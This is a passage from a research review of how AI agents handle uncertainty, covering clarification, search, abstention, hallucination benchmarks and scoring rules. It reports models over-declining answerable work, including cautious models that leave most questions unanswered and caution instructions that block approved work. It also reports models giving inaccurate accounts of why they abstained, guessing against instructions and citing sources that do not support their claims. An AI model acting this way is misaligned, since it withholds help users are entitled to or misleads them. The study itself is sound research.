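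Ling and colleagues asked the models whether they had abstained because of their own limits or because the problem had no answer. The models gave the second reason for at least 94.6% of the abstentions, although every one of these problems was solvable. An agent that made the same mistake would ask its user for a detail that the user had already supplied.

Abstention was still somewhat informative. The models chose "Unknown" on 85.1% of problems whose facts did not settle the conclusion, compared with 34.5% of solvable ones. If half of all problems were unsolvable, about 71% of the "Unknown" answers would be correct. If only one in ten were unsolvable, the figure would fall to about 22%. An agent whose users usually give complete instructions is closer to the second case.

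The tests used single questions without tools, and the three main models are all small or inexpensive versions. In a separate comparison of Gemma models, the effect of instruction tuning on abstention largely disappeared at the larger sizes, so the strongest agents may be much less affected.

### Does asking improve the result?

A question can help even if the agent asked it for the wrong reason, because the reply may contain useful information. When Vijayvargiya and colleagues required agents to ask about the shortened issues, all six models solved significantly more of them, up to 74% more in relative terms. Sonnet 4's success rate reached 89% of its rate on the complete issues, while DeepSeek-V2 reached 59% and Llama 54%.

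Part of this gain may come from extra help, because the simulated user knew which files needed changing as well as the complete issue. Sonnet 4 obtained these file locations on only 12% of issues, so they explain little of its improvement. DeepSeek-V2 obtained them on 31% of issues, and it solved 13% of those compared with 5% of the rest.

Asking did not consistently help in Matsnev's tests. With separate scores instead of a single confidence score, GLM-4.7's success rate in the shop rose from 11% to 19%, but GPT-5.1's fell from 25% to 14%. In the household, DeepSeek's fell from 54% to 23%. The agents sometimes spent much of their reasoning on whether the request was complete and little on the task itself.

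The newest evidence comes from 100 software projects based on paid freelance jobs. In a test by Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Clar*, an agent receives an incomplete request, questions a simulated client for as long as it likes, and then builds the software without further help. The project passes only if the software passes every test. Li and colleagues compared this with two other conditions for two of their nine models:

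| Model | No questions allowed | Questions allowed | Complete requirements given |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% | 49% | 75% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5% | 39% | 71% |

Asking questions closed 62% of the gap in scores between incomplete and complete requirements for Luna and 52% for GLM-5.3 Flash. Scores without questions were very low partly because the tests expect particular commands, inputs and outputs, which an agent may be able to learn only from the client. A real client might accept a sensible alternative.

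Agents also sometimes misunderstood what the client told them. When the researchers questioned the agents about initially hidden requirements that the client had fully explained, the share they got wrong ranged from 2.8% to 6.4% across the nine models. Even this small share matters, because each project has about five requirements and failing one is enough to fail the whole project.

GPT-6 Astra had the highest pass rate of the nine agents, at 67%. But Li and colleagues instructed every agent to clarify important details, and every request the agents could ask about was incomplete. The results show that questions help when information is missing, but not whether the newest agents would ask without being told to, or whether they would also question a client who had already explained everything.

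## Does access to search and other tools make agents express doubt more accurately?

Search makes agents more accurate, but there is little evidence that it helps them express doubt at the right time. A search can supply the missing fact, which removes the reason for doubt, or it can return related text that doesn't answer the question, which makes a guess look supported.

Suppose the Berlin traveller asks whether the Linden's pool is open on Sunday mornings. If the hotel's website lists the opening hours, the agent can answer. If the website has only a photograph of the pool, the agent should say it could not find the hours. An agent that replies "Yes, it's open" and links to the website has made up the answer, but the traveller sees a real source next to it.

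### How much search reduces hallucination

In *HalluHard*, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) built a set of 950 opening questions about legal cases, research, medical guidelines and coding. They tested models on 500 of these, 100 from each of the first three fields and all 200 on coding, and ran some of the models both with and without web search. They told the models to cite a source for every factual claim. In each conversation, a second model played the user and asked two follow-up questions.

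For law, research and medicine, a judge model picked out individual claims, fetched the cited sources and checked whether each source existed and whether it supported the claim. The hallucination rate is the share of claims that failed either check, out of at most 1,500 checked per model in each field. For coding, it is the share of 600 replies that contained at least one invented package or function, or a similar error.

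| Field | Claude Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.5 with search | GPT-5.2 Thinking | GPT-5.2 Thinking with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal cases (claims) | 44.8% | 33.0% | 33.5% | 35.6% |
| Research questions (claims) | 84.0% | 29.6% | 75.3% | 52.6% |
| Medical guidelines (claims) | 85.6% | 29.2% | 74.0% | 48.8% |
| Coding (whole replies) | 25.7% | 29.0% | 32.2% | 15.8% |
| Average of the four | 60.0% | 30.2% | 53.8% | 38.2% |

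Search halved the average hallucination rate for Opus 4.5, but that average combines rates measured per claim with rates measured per reply. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often* gives the average with search as about 30% of "cases", a term that doesn't distinguish claims from replies. In the three fields measured per claim, the average fell with search from about 71% to 31% for Opus and from 61% to 46% for GPT-5.2. The rate rose slightly for Opus in coding and for GPT-5.2 in law, but both increases are within sampling error.

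These rates measure how often the cited source fails to support a claim, and some of the unsupported claims may still be true. The judge also makes mistakes. On about 120 claims from research questions, it agreed with human annotators 88% of the time about whether the source supported the claim, while the two annotators agreed with each other 93% of the time.

### Real sources that do not support the claim

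On research questions, search removed most of the false references. The share of claims with a false reference fell from 38.6% to 7.0% for Opus and from 28.1% to 6.4% for GPT-5.2. The share with unsupported content fell from 83.9% to 29.5% for Opus, but only from 73.8% to 51.6% for GPT-5.2.

These shares overlap because a claim can fail both checks. Since every hallucinated claim either has a false reference or cites a real source that does not support it, the second group can be found by subtraction:

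$$P(\text{real source, unsupported claim}) = P(\text{hallucination}) - P(\text{false reference}) .$$

With search, the share of all claims that cited a real source but lacked support in it fell from 45.4% to 22.6% for Opus, but hardly changed for GPT-5.2, from 47.2% to 46.2%. Search therefore removed the GPT-5.2 errors that a reader could catch by looking up the reference, but left almost all of those that a reader could catch only by reading the source. Among claims that cited a real source, about half of GPT-5.2's still lacked support in it, compared with about a quarter of Opus's.

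Fan and colleagues note that many research papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models could not open directly from the search results. They also found that GPT cited research papers more often and Claude cited encyclopedias more often, which probably explains some of the difference. An agent that has seen only a paper's title and abstract could tell the user so. The published rates do not cover hedges, so we cannot tell from them how often the models did this.

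A separate test suggests that partial information makes models less likely to decline to answer. Fan and colleagues asked models 350 short questions, some about invented artworks and papers and others about real but obscure ones. The models tended to decline the questions about invented items and guess on those about obscure ones. Fan and colleagues suggest that models retain a little information about obscure items from training, enough to prompt an answer but not to get it right. A relevant but incomplete search result might have the same effect.

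The agent's own earlier replies can also mislead it. Between 3% and 20% of the false references in the first turn reappeared later in the conversation. Hallucination rates rose with each turn in the fields that required citations but fell in coding, probably because the follow-up questions there were narrower.

### Questions that no search can answer

Some questions have no answer in any source. Xie and colleagues built a set of 1,188 questions, half of them unanswerable. The unanswerable ones ask about unknown facts such as future events, contain a false premise, or leave out a detail. "What is the capital of Georgia?", for example, could refer to the country or the US state. Nine models answered the questions with and without a tool that searched Wikipedia.

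With search, average accuracy on the answerable questions rose from 55.5% to 68.8%. The average abstention rate on the unanswerable questions fell from 54.7% to 47.7%, which Xie and colleagues describe as a 12.8% fall, a relative change. The 54.7% is the published average, but the nine models' individual scores average 53.6%.

Most of the fall came from one small model, Hermes3-3B, whose abstention rate dropped from 60.8% to 27.5%. The other eight models' average fell by only 2.5 points, from 52.7% to 50.2%, and Kimi-K2 abstained slightly more often with search. Their average fell more on questions with a missing detail, from about 27% to 23%. So for most of these models, search neither improved abstention nor harmed it much.

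These figures also do not show whether search made abstention a better sign that a question was unanswerable. That depends on how often the models declined answerable questions, and Xie and colleagues report accuracy but not abstention for those. If search made the models decline far fewer answerable questions, an abstention could be more informative with search even though it was less common.

The models abstained less often on unanswerable questions when they could search more. When Xie and colleagues raised the limit on o4-mini's searches from zero to 19, its accuracy on answerable questions levelled off after about seven searches, while its abstention rate on unanswerable ones kept falling. Six models also abstained less often with full web search (46.5%) than with Wikipedia (50.2%), although they answered slightly more of the answerable questions correctly.

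The retrieved text may explain part of this. A judge model sorted the documents into those that seemed to support an answer and those that suggested there was none. The tested models abstained on 16% to 20% of unanswerable questions when they found only documents that seemed to support an answer, and on 89% to 99% when they found only documents that suggested there was none. But people mostly write about what they know, so only 13% to 22% of the documents retrieved for unanswerable questions suggested there was no answer.

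The questions could also have caused this difference. The ambiguity in a question about the capital of Georgia is easy to miss even without search, and a search returns pages about Tbilisi or Atlanta. A famous unsolved problem is easier to recognize, and pages about it usually describe it as unsolved. When Xie and colleagues added ten artificial documents per question saying that the question had no answer, abstention rose by only 3.6 points. The documents may have ranked too low in the search results to have much effect.

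### Forecasts based on invented figures

Aggarwal (2026), in *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act*, changed the evidence but kept the question the same. The agent plays an analyst whose client asks something nobody can know, such as whether a share price will be higher in ten trading days. It can give a forecast with a probability, search the web, or decline because the outcome is unpredictable.

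Given only the question, 12 models gave a forecast 6.5% of the time. The rate rose to 14.8% with two past prices and 54.0% with a full panel of technical indicators. It was only 3.5% when the panel belonged to a different asset, so the rate depended on whether the data was for the right asset.

A second experiment tested whether the figures had to be true. For 24 combinations of asset and date, Aggarwal replaced some or all of the figures with values for the same asset from another date. The models could not notice the substitution.

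| What the agent saw | Share of decisions with a forecast |
|---|---|
| Short panel, real figures | 24.5% |
| Full panel, real figures | 37.6% |
| Full panel, real prices but false indicators | 38.3% |
| Full panel, all figures false | 36.8% |

The agents made as many forecasts with the false figures as with the real ones. Aggarwal sometimes calls the first row "no panel", but the method section describes a short panel with a price, a recent change and two indicators, so the difference of 12 to 14 points is the effect of adding more figures to that panel. The agents' error was to treat a fuller panel as a reason to forecast, when even the real figures could not predict the outcome. Believing the false figures was not a mistake, since nothing about them looked wrong.

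Three Claude models accounted for nearly all of the effect. Claude Sonnet 5 gave a forecast 4% of the time with the short panel, 63% with the full panel and 71% with false indicators. Two OpenAI models and Google's Gemma almost always gave a forecast, whichever panel they received. Four other models never gave one, though most of the replies from one of them were unreadable. These patterns do not hold for other questions. On cryptocurrency, sports and weather, Claude Haiku 4.5 never gave a forecast with the fullest evidence, although it had given one for nearly half of the full panels in the earlier experiment.

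As a control, Aggarwal asked questions that could be answered from the panels, such as whether an indicator was above 42.6. The models declined none of the 864 questions and got 99.9% of their answers right, so they could read the panels and were not too cautious here.

However, most of the forecasts expressed considerable doubt. Aggarwal counted every forecast, whatever its probability, but counting only those at least 15 points from 50% reduces the rate with the full panel from 54.0% to 7.5%. A forecast of "54% likely to rise" is close to a coin toss, so the panels mainly turned refusals into hedged answers.

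Those hedged answers were still worse forecasts than always saying 50%, with a Brier score of 0.281 compared with 0.250. The average stated probability was only 7.7 points from 50% with the full panel and 4.7 points with the question alone, so a test that measured only stated confidence would hardly detect the change in the agents' behaviour.

### Agents that keep searching a broken source

The models may have given forecasts because they did not realize the outcome was unpredictable, or because they realized it and answered anyway. To find out, Aggarwal told them to first decide whether anyone could know the outcome, and then choose what to do. With the full panel, they said in 90% of cases that nobody could know, and gave a forecast in fewer than 1% of those cases. Their overall forecast rate fell from 54.0% to 10.2%. An instruction of similar length to be thorough reduced it only to 47.6%.

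Aggarwal concludes that the models have the right judgment but do not use it. But the instruction used to measure that judgment may also have prompted it, since the models may not consider whether the outcome is knowable in an ordinary run.

Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, reduced this problem by asking for the judgment in a copy of the conversation, which the agent never saw again. Their agents used a search tool to answer questions that required facts from two of ten paragraphs. Each agent had eight actions. In some runs, the researchers broke the tool so that it returned only paragraphs from unrelated questions. In others, it worked throughout, recovered after one to three failures, or broke partway through.

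The researchers tested Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 5, four open-weight models from the Qwen and Llama families, and Search-R1, an agent trained to search. Wherever they recorded the models' judgments, the models called the broken tool's results useless 97% to 100% of the time. Most could also recognize a helpful paragraph, but Qwen2.5-7B did so only 57% of the time, and Search-R1 called 89% of real results useless.

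Five of the seven agents rarely stopped searching to give an answer, doing so on at most 7% of questions even after five useless results in a row. Claude Haiku 4.5 reached this point on 284 questions and answered only one. When the researchers forced it to answer all 284, it got 114 right.

An agent might stop because the evidence is useless or simply because it has taken many steps. To separate the two, Zhang and colleagues compared decisions at the same step of a run:

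$$D = P(\text{answers} \mid \text{all results useless}) - P(\text{answers} \mid \text{latest useless, an earlier one useful}) .$$

A positive $D$ means that repeated useless results make the agent more likely to stop. A negative $D$ means that the agent answers more readily when it has found something useful. If the agent goes only by the number of steps, $D$ is zero. For the four open-weight models, $D$ was between −0.11 and −0.02. These models sensibly answered more readily after a useful result, but they did not learn to give up on a source that kept failing.

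Claude Sonnet 5 was a partial exception. It scored +0.12 on a version of $D$ based on when the tool broke, but it still used all its actions on 45% of the questions where a rule of stopping after five useless results would have applied.

Zhang and colleagues tried telling the agents that they could answer from memory, how many actions they had, or how many useless results they had seen in a row. None of this information made the 7- to 8-billion-parameter models stop in response to the evidence. When they knew the limit was eight actions, they mostly answered on the eighth, and when it was 16, they waited until the sixteenth.

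The behaviour changed when the software around the agent forced it to answer after five consecutive judgments of "useless". Across all search-tool conditions, this raised accuracy by 3 to 10 points for the four open-weight models and Claude Haiku 4.5. A control that applied the same rule to random signals scored 1 to 3 points lower, so some of the benefit came from the agents' own judgments. Some probably also came from making them answer.

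Continuing to search was sometimes reasonable, because the basic instructions did not mention the limit on actions or that an unanswered question counted as wrong, and each search carried no penalty. Once the agents knew the limit, waiting until the last action to answer often gave about as many correct answers as the enforced rule. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that agents do not act on their judgments than that this makes their answers worse.

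### Recognizing doubt or acting on it

When a source is plainly broken, agents mainly fail to act on their own judgment of it. The judgments that open-weight models gave when researchers questioned them in copied conversations matched their written reasoning at 87% to 96% of decision points, so the question did not create the judgments. After five results they had described in writing as useless, the smaller models gave an answer on fewer than 1% of questions.

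Aggarwal's models followed their judgment once they had stated it, whereas a running count of useless results did not make Zhang and colleagues' smaller models stop. Differences between the tasks may explain this. In Aggarwal's task, a model that judged an outcome unknowable could simply decline, which was one of its three options. After judging a search result useless, Zhang and colleagues' agents still had to combine several judgments to decide whether to search again or give up. Aggarwal also used more capable models.

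Models are worse at recognizing useless search results when the text looks relevant. Zhang and colleagues also had the broken tool return the right pages with every supporting fact removed, and the models then called the results useless only 76% to 97% of the time, depending on the model. Unsupported claims with real citations in HalluHard are closer to this situation, but Fan and colleagues did not ask the models whether their sources supported what they had written. The models may have failed to notice the lack of support, or noticed it and written the claims anyway.

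An agent that gives up on a search and answers from memory can mislead the user. When Claude Haiku 4.5 had to answer from memory, 170 of its 284 answers were wrong. A user would need to be told that the search had failed and that the answer came from memory. Zhang and colleagues' scoring gives no credit for such a warning, and "I couldn't find this" would receive the same mark as a wrong answer.

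## Do the strongest models avoid hallucination by declining to answer?

Some of them do. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon leads Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the newest version of Jackson and colleagues' test of factual knowledge, which models take without tools. The model's scores imply that, out of every 100 questions, it gets about 59 right and five wrong, and declines or only partly answers about 37. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 gets 68 right and 22 wrong, and declines or only partly answers just ten.

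The best scores have risen steeply since 2025, mostly because models know more. But two of the largest gains between a model and its successor came mainly because the successor declined to answer more often.

### Why most tests reward a guess

*Why Language Models Hallucinate*, by three researchers at OpenAI and one at Georgia Tech, argues that models guess because developers train and judge them on tests that reward guessing. Suppose a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". The researchers prove that declining is then never a model's best choice, however unsure it is of the answer, because a wrong answer scores the same as declining and some answer always has a chance of being right.

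They also explain why a model lacks some of the facts it is asked for. In the first stage of training, a model learns to imitate a large body of text, but arbitrary facts such as birthdays follow no pattern it could learn. If 20% of the birthdays in the text appear only once, the theory predicts that the model will give false birthdays in at least 20% of cases. Later training could teach it to decline those questions, but not if the developer's tests give it no credit for declining.

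The proposed remedy is to charge for errors and to state the charge in the instructions. The test sets a confidence threshold $t$. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses $t/(1-t)$ points. A model with probability $q$ of being right can then expect to score

$$q - (1-q)\,\frac{t}{1-t} = \frac{q-t}{1-t}$$

by answering. This is positive only when $q$ is greater than $t$, so the model should answer when its confidence exceeds the threshold and decline otherwise. Suppose that a model is 60% confident:

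| Scoring rule | Loss for an error | Expected score for answering | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy only ($t = 0$) | 0 | 0.6 | Answer |
| $t = 0.5$ | 1 | 0.2 | Answer |
| $t = 0.75$ | 3 | −0.6 | Decline |
| $t = 0.9$ | 9 | −3.0 | Decline |

The paper prints the penalty for $t = 0.75$ as 2, but its formula gives 3. A penalty of 2 corresponds to a threshold of two thirds. A model that is 70% confident would gain 0.1 points on average by answering under a penalty of 2, but lose 0.2 under a penalty of 3. The AA-Omniscience index deducts one point for each error, which corresponds to $t = 0.5$.

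### How far the scoring explains the guessing

The researchers reviewed ten popular benchmarks and found that nine grade answers as simply right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". In the tenth, WildBench, a language model rates each reply from 1 to 10, but the researchers suspect that admitting ignorance might still score below a fair reply that contains a hallucination. On SWE-bench, one of the nine, a coding agent's fix either passes the tests or fails, so an agent that reports it could not find the bug scores the same as one that submits a broken fix. Access to search does not change this, because when a search fails, a wrong guess still scores no worse than admitting ignorance.

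The mathematics is sound, but the link between scoring and model behaviour is less certain. The paper includes no experiment in which changing the scoring changes a model's behaviour. It also reports that DeepSeek-V3 guessed when asked for the first author's birthday, despite being told to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different wrong dates.

Jackson and colleagues' test shows the same problem on a larger scale. Its instructions also discourage guessing, yet OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, at its highest reasoning setting, gave a wrong answer to 92% of the questions it did not get right. Training may have led the model to guess regardless of instructions, which would fit the incentive argument. Or its confidence may have been a poor guide to whether its answers were correct, in which case stating a confidence threshold would help little.

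Developers can also train a model to decline when the main scoreboards give them no reason to. OpenAI's announcement of *Why Language Models Hallucinate* compares two of its small models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, using figures from the company's own report on GPT-5:

| | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| Declined | 52% | 1% |

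The older o4-mini would rank first on accuracy alone, although it was wrong almost three times as often as the more cautious model. Deducting even a twentieth of a point for each error would reverse the order. OpenAI still released the more cautious model, so the incentive to guess is evidently not overwhelming.

Despite its caution, the newer model was still unreliable. It answered 48% of the questions and got 22% right, so its answers were wrong more often than right. To reach even the 50% threshold on this test, it would have needed to decline more often or choose better which questions to decline.

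### Knowing more or declining more

The AA-Omniscience index subtracts wrong answers from right ones, so any change in it can be split into the change in right answers and the change in wrong ones. The table follows the leading models on the original 6,000 questions and includes GPT-5.6 Sol for comparison with its successor. Most shares of wrong and declined answers are calculated from the published accuracy, hallucination rate or index.

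| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Hallucination rate | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.1 Opus, November 2025 | 36% | 31% | 33% | 48% | 4.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | 53% | 40% | 7% | about 85% | 13 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, April 2026 | at most 56% | at most 23% | at least 21% | about 50% | 33 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, highest setting | about 58% | 39% | 3% | 92% | about 19 |
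| GPT-6 Astra, highest setting, September 2026 | about 62% | 19% | 19% | 51% | about 43 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, September 2026 | 67% | 24% | 9% | 73% | 43 |

Claude 4.1 Opus led at first because it declined to answer more often than its rivals. Jackson and colleagues found that GPT-5 and Grok 4 were slightly more accurate than Opus, at 39%, but had hallucination rates of 81% and 64%. By these figures, GPT-5 gave about 49 wrong answers per 100 questions, compared with 31 for Opus. Only three of the 36 models gave more right answers than wrong ones.

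Gemini 3 Pro then took the lead by answering more questions correctly. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reports that it was 14 points more accurate than Grok 4 and had an index of 13, which together imply about 40 wrong answers per 100 questions. That is nine more wrong answers than Opus gave, but Gemini also gave 17 more right ones.

Gemini 3 Pro's successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, ranked first in Jackson and colleagues' April 2026 results, with a score of 33. It was no more accurate than Gemini 3 Pro, whose accuracy had by then risen slightly to 56%, so the improvement must have come from declining more often and giving fewer wrong answers. The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* reports that the hallucination rate fell by 38 percentage points.

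OpenAI made a similar change between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that the hallucination rate fell from 92% to 51% at the highest reasoning setting while accuracy rose by 4 points. If Astra's index at that setting was 43, as it was one setting lower, its accuracy was about 62% and Sol's about 58%. On that assumption, the index rose by about 23 points, 4 from more right answers and about 19 from fewer wrong ones. At most a few of Sol's errors became right answers, so most of the reduction in errors came from declining or from partial answers.

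Sol had declined about as rarely as GPT-5.5, which left six in 100 questions unanswered. OpenAI's main models therefore seem to have changed with Astra, a year after the company published its argument against guessing.

Across the whole period, the index rose more from gains in right answers than from reductions in wrong ones. Fable 5.1 scores about 38 points higher than Claude 4.1 Opus, with 31 of those points coming from more right answers and 7 from fewer wrong ones. It declines 9 questions in 100, compared with 33 for Opus. Even Astra declines fewer questions than Opus did. A model with more knowledge can answer more questions correctly, so a falling rate of refusal does not by itself mean that the model has become more prone to guessing.

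Astra and Fable 5.1 have almost the same index, but Fable gets about five more questions right per 100 and about five more wrong. In Jackson and colleagues' September results, Astra scored 44 on its "high" setting, but a one-point lead is within sampling error. Astra scored no better on the two settings above that, so longer reasoning did not help it judge when to answer.

### When a low hallucination rate means little

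MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest hallucination rate on the September list, at 1%. A point in OpenAI's announcement might seem to explain this result. According to OpenAI, small models can identify their limits more easily, because a model that knows no Māori can decline a question in Māori, whereas one that knows some has to estimate its confidence.

But a model that declined every question would also have a very low hallucination rate. MiniCPM5-1B declined or partly answered 99% of the questions it did not get right. Even if it had matched the much stronger Claude 4.5 Haiku, which answered 16% correctly, it would have left about 83 of every 100 questions without a full answer. Its size suggests that it got fewer right, which would mean it left even more. Its 1% rate therefore almost certainly comes from declining most of the test, and does not show that the model can distinguish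 the questions it would get right from those it would get wrong.

Larger models can also have a low hallucination rate because they decline often. In April, xAI's Grok 4.20 had the lowest rate on the list, at 17%, but its index was outside the top three and so no higher than 20. Together, these figures imply an accuracy of at most about 32%, compared with 57% for GPT-5.5. Grok would have misled users less often than GPT-5.5, but it would also have been much less helpful.

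### What declining costs

In October 2026, Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy and released version 1.1. Its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists 3,000 questions for this version. Most models score lower on the new set, so its results are not comparable with earlier ones. Across 86 models, scores on the public and private questions were on average within 0.2 points of each other, so there is little sign that models had memorized the public ones.

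The results separate the cautious models from the others more clearly than before:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 37% | 11% | 54 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 69% | 46 |

(The first row adds up to 101% because of rounding.) Excluding partial answers, about 93% of Carbon's answers were right, compared with 76% of Fable's. But a user who asked each model 100 such questions would get about nine fewer right answers from Carbon.

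Which model is more useful depends on how heavily errors are penalized. If each error loses $k$ points, Fable scores $68 - 22k$ and Carbon about $58.6 - 4.6k$. The scores are equal when $k$ is about 0.54, which corresponds to answering only when at least 35% confident. Fable is slightly better for someone who wants an answer even when it has only a one-in-three chance of being right, while Carbon is better for anyone who needs more certainty than that.

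This comparison probably overstates how much accuracy Carbon loses by declining to answer. The two models come from different companies, and Carbon may not know some of the facts that Fable gets right. Comparing models from the same company suggests a smaller loss, since Astra declined much more often than Sol and was still more accurate.

A fairer test would repeat the 37 questions Carbon declined and tell it to make its best guess, much as Ling and colleagues did with logic problems. If Carbon had declined only when its chance of being right was below 50%, it would get fewer than half of them right. A higher share would mean it had declined questions it should have answered.

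Google's Gemini 4 Argon is even more cautious, with the lowest hallucination rate on the new list, 4%. But its net score is no higher than Fable's 46, so its accuracy cannot be much above 48%, and it leaves at least about half the questions without a full answer. Per 100 questions, Carbon gives about two or three more wrong answers than Argon would at that accuracy, and at least ten more right ones.

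Declining to answer from memory should be less of a drawback when a model has tools, because an agent that recognizes a gap can search instead of stopping. Jackson and colleagues therefore suggest that models with modest knowledge and a low hallucination rate may suit work with tools. Their test does not measure whether models that decline well from memory also search at the right moments. The HalluHard results are a reason for caution, because models with search still cited real sources for claims those sources did not support.

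### How scoreboards for agents treat doubt

Artificial Analysis also counts hallucination in its Intelligence Index, which combines nine tests. Accuracy on AA-Omniscience makes up 10% of the index, and the share of non-correct replies that are not wrong answers makes up 5%. This is close to what OpenAI's researchers proposed, since it penalizes errors in a widely used scoreboard. With these weights, Carbon earns about 10.3 points out of 15 and Fable 5.1 about 8.4.

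The price is an odd one, however, because it depends on the model's other answers. Let $c$ be the accuracy and $h$ the hallucination rate, both as fractions. One more answer in place of a refusal raises the total only if its chance of being right is above

$$\frac{1}{1 + 2(1-c) - h} .$$

For Carbon, the threshold is about 58%. For Fable 5.1, it is above 100%, so replacing a refusal with a right answer would slightly lower its total. If Fable got 69 questions right instead of 68, its 22 errors would be divided by 31 questions instead of 32, and the rise in its hallucination rate would slightly outweigh the gain in accuracy. The effect is tiny, but a flat penalty for each error would avoid it and give every model the same threshold.

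Most of the Intelligence Index comes from other tests, several of which give agents long tasks. These tests differ in how they treat uncertainty. AutomationBench-AA has 657 tasks in simulated business programs such as email and spreadsheets. An agent's score on each task is the share of objectives it completes, or zero if it breaks any "guardrail", a condition that is true at the start and must still be true at the end.

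This rule produces its own confidence threshold. Suppose that an agent has completed $m$ objectives and is considering an action that will either complete one more or break a guardrail. With probability $q$ of success, the action pays only if

$$q(m+1) > m, \qquad \text{or} \qquad q > \frac{m}{m+1} .$$

An agent that has completed no objectives should take any chance of completing one. After four objectives, it should continue only if it is more than 80% confident of success, and after nine, only if it is more than 90% confident. The benchmark therefore rewards stopping when the agent has many completed objectives to lose, which a score based on accuracy alone would not do. GPT-6 Astra scored 69% and GPT-5.6 Sol 60%, but the overall score does not show whether Astra broke fewer guardrails or just finished more objectives.

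Harvey LAB-AA, a test of legal work, gives no credit to a document that contains a material hallucination, even if it meets every other requirement. This rule discourages an agent from adding unnecessary claims, but not from guessing at a fact the document must contain, because a wrong guess and an omission both score zero.

AA-Briefcase, which simulates several weeks of office work, gives agents a tool for abandoning a task. The instructions allow this only for impossible tasks, not "to escape difficulty". Agents cannot ask the user questions, and must record any assumptions in a summary when they submit their work. An agent that is unsure what a task requires but can still complete it should therefore choose an interpretation, finish the task and state its assumptions.

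### Whether hedging can replace declining

When a model states an assumption instead of refusing, the user gets both the work and a reason to check it. Yona and colleagues base their proposal on this advantage. If only confident errors count as hallucinations, a model could be both useful and honest by giving its best guess with a suitable hedge.

Giving a less specific answer is another way to avoid a false statement. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* gives the example of answering "Sometime in autumn", which a model could do when it doesn't know an exact date. AA-Omniscience gives little reward for such answers. When the expected answer for the energy content of a type of coal coke is 24.8, "25" counts as partly correct and earns zero on the index, the same as declining.

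The five models in *Wrong with Confidence* hedged about 25% of their wrong answers and 11% of their right ones. If Fable 5.1 hedged at the same rates, it would hedge about five of its 22 errors per 100 questions and seven or eight of its right answers. That would leave about 17 confident errors, compared with fewer than five errors of any kind from Carbon. By this rough estimate, Fable would need to hedge 79% of its errors to bring its confident errors down to Carbon's total, about twice the rate of the best of those five models.

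Those five models were not told to hedge, and Fable may hedge better, especially if told to. Jackson and colleagues' grader also classes some tentative replies as "not attempted", so the count of 22 may already exclude some of Fable's hedged errors. Still, the calculation shows that redefining hallucination would remove most of the difference between the two models only if hedging became far more accurate than in that study.

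The proposal also needs a scoring rule that penalizes hedging. Suppose a confident answer gains 1 point if right and loses 3 if wrong, while a hedged answer gains 1 point if right and loses nothing if wrong. A model should then hedge every answer it has any doubt about, and users would learn nothing from the hedges.

One solution is to give hedged answers smaller gains and losses, such as half a point either way. If a model has probability $q$ of being right, its expected score would then be $4q - 3$ for a confident answer, $q - 0.5$ for a hedged one and 0 for declining. It should decline below 50%, hedge between 50% and about 83%, and answer confidently above that. The model that was 60% confident and had to decline when $t$ was 0.75 could now give a hedged answer, with an expected score of 0.1 points.

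## What makes agents express uncertainty at the right time?

Training a model to value "I don't know" or adding a separate check on its answers can make it decline questions it would have got wrong. Telling an agent to be careful is less reliable and sometimes stops it from doing work the user has already approved. Most of the training results come from small models answering single questions, so they may not carry over to strong agents.

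A fair test of any remedy compares the errors it avoids with the correct answers or completed tasks it loses. Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 questions right and 40 wrong. If it declines half the questions at random, it avoids about 20 errors and loses about 30 right answers, but it is no better at selecting which questions to answer. A remedy that reduces errors without losing right answers is clearly an improvement. One that loses some should at least avoid many more errors per lost answer than random declining does.

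### The decision inside the model

Before a language model writes its first word, it computes a score for every word it could write. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, used these scores to measure which way a model leans:

$$\Delta = z_{\text{answer}} - z_{\text{abstain}} .$$

Here $z_{\text{abstain}}$ is the highest score of any word that would begin a phrase such as "I don't know", and $z_{\text{answer}}$ is the highest score of any other word. A positive margin means the model leans towards answering, and its sign matched what the model then did 97.6% of the time.

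The researchers tested ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. Some of the questions had no answer, for example because the researchers had removed a document the model needed. The margin was usually lower for these questions, and it separated them from answerable ones with an average AUROC of 0.81. The models therefore had some information about which questions were unanswerable, but they still answered about 30% of them.

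To find the parts responsible, the researchers attached an adjustable gate to each attention head, which moves information between words, and to each processing block between the attention layers. They trained the gates to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones, once with added pressure to open every gate and once with added pressure to close every gate. A part promotes answering if its gate stays open under pressure to close, and promotes abstaining if its gate stays closed under pressure to open. These parts form the "commit-abstain circuit", which made up about 5% of the components in a typical model. The parts that promote answering tend to sit in earlier layers, while those that promote abstaining act later and are often too weak to reverse the decision.

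Nguyen and colleagues then amplified each group of parts up to threefold. They also trained a small separate network to determine from the circuit's activity whether the model should answer.

| Change | Answerable questions declined | Unanswerable questions answered |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.0% | 29.6% |
| Abstaining parts amplified | 41.5% | 19.7% |
| Answering parts amplified | 21.0% | 41.8% |
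| Decision made by the small network | 12.7% | about 25% |

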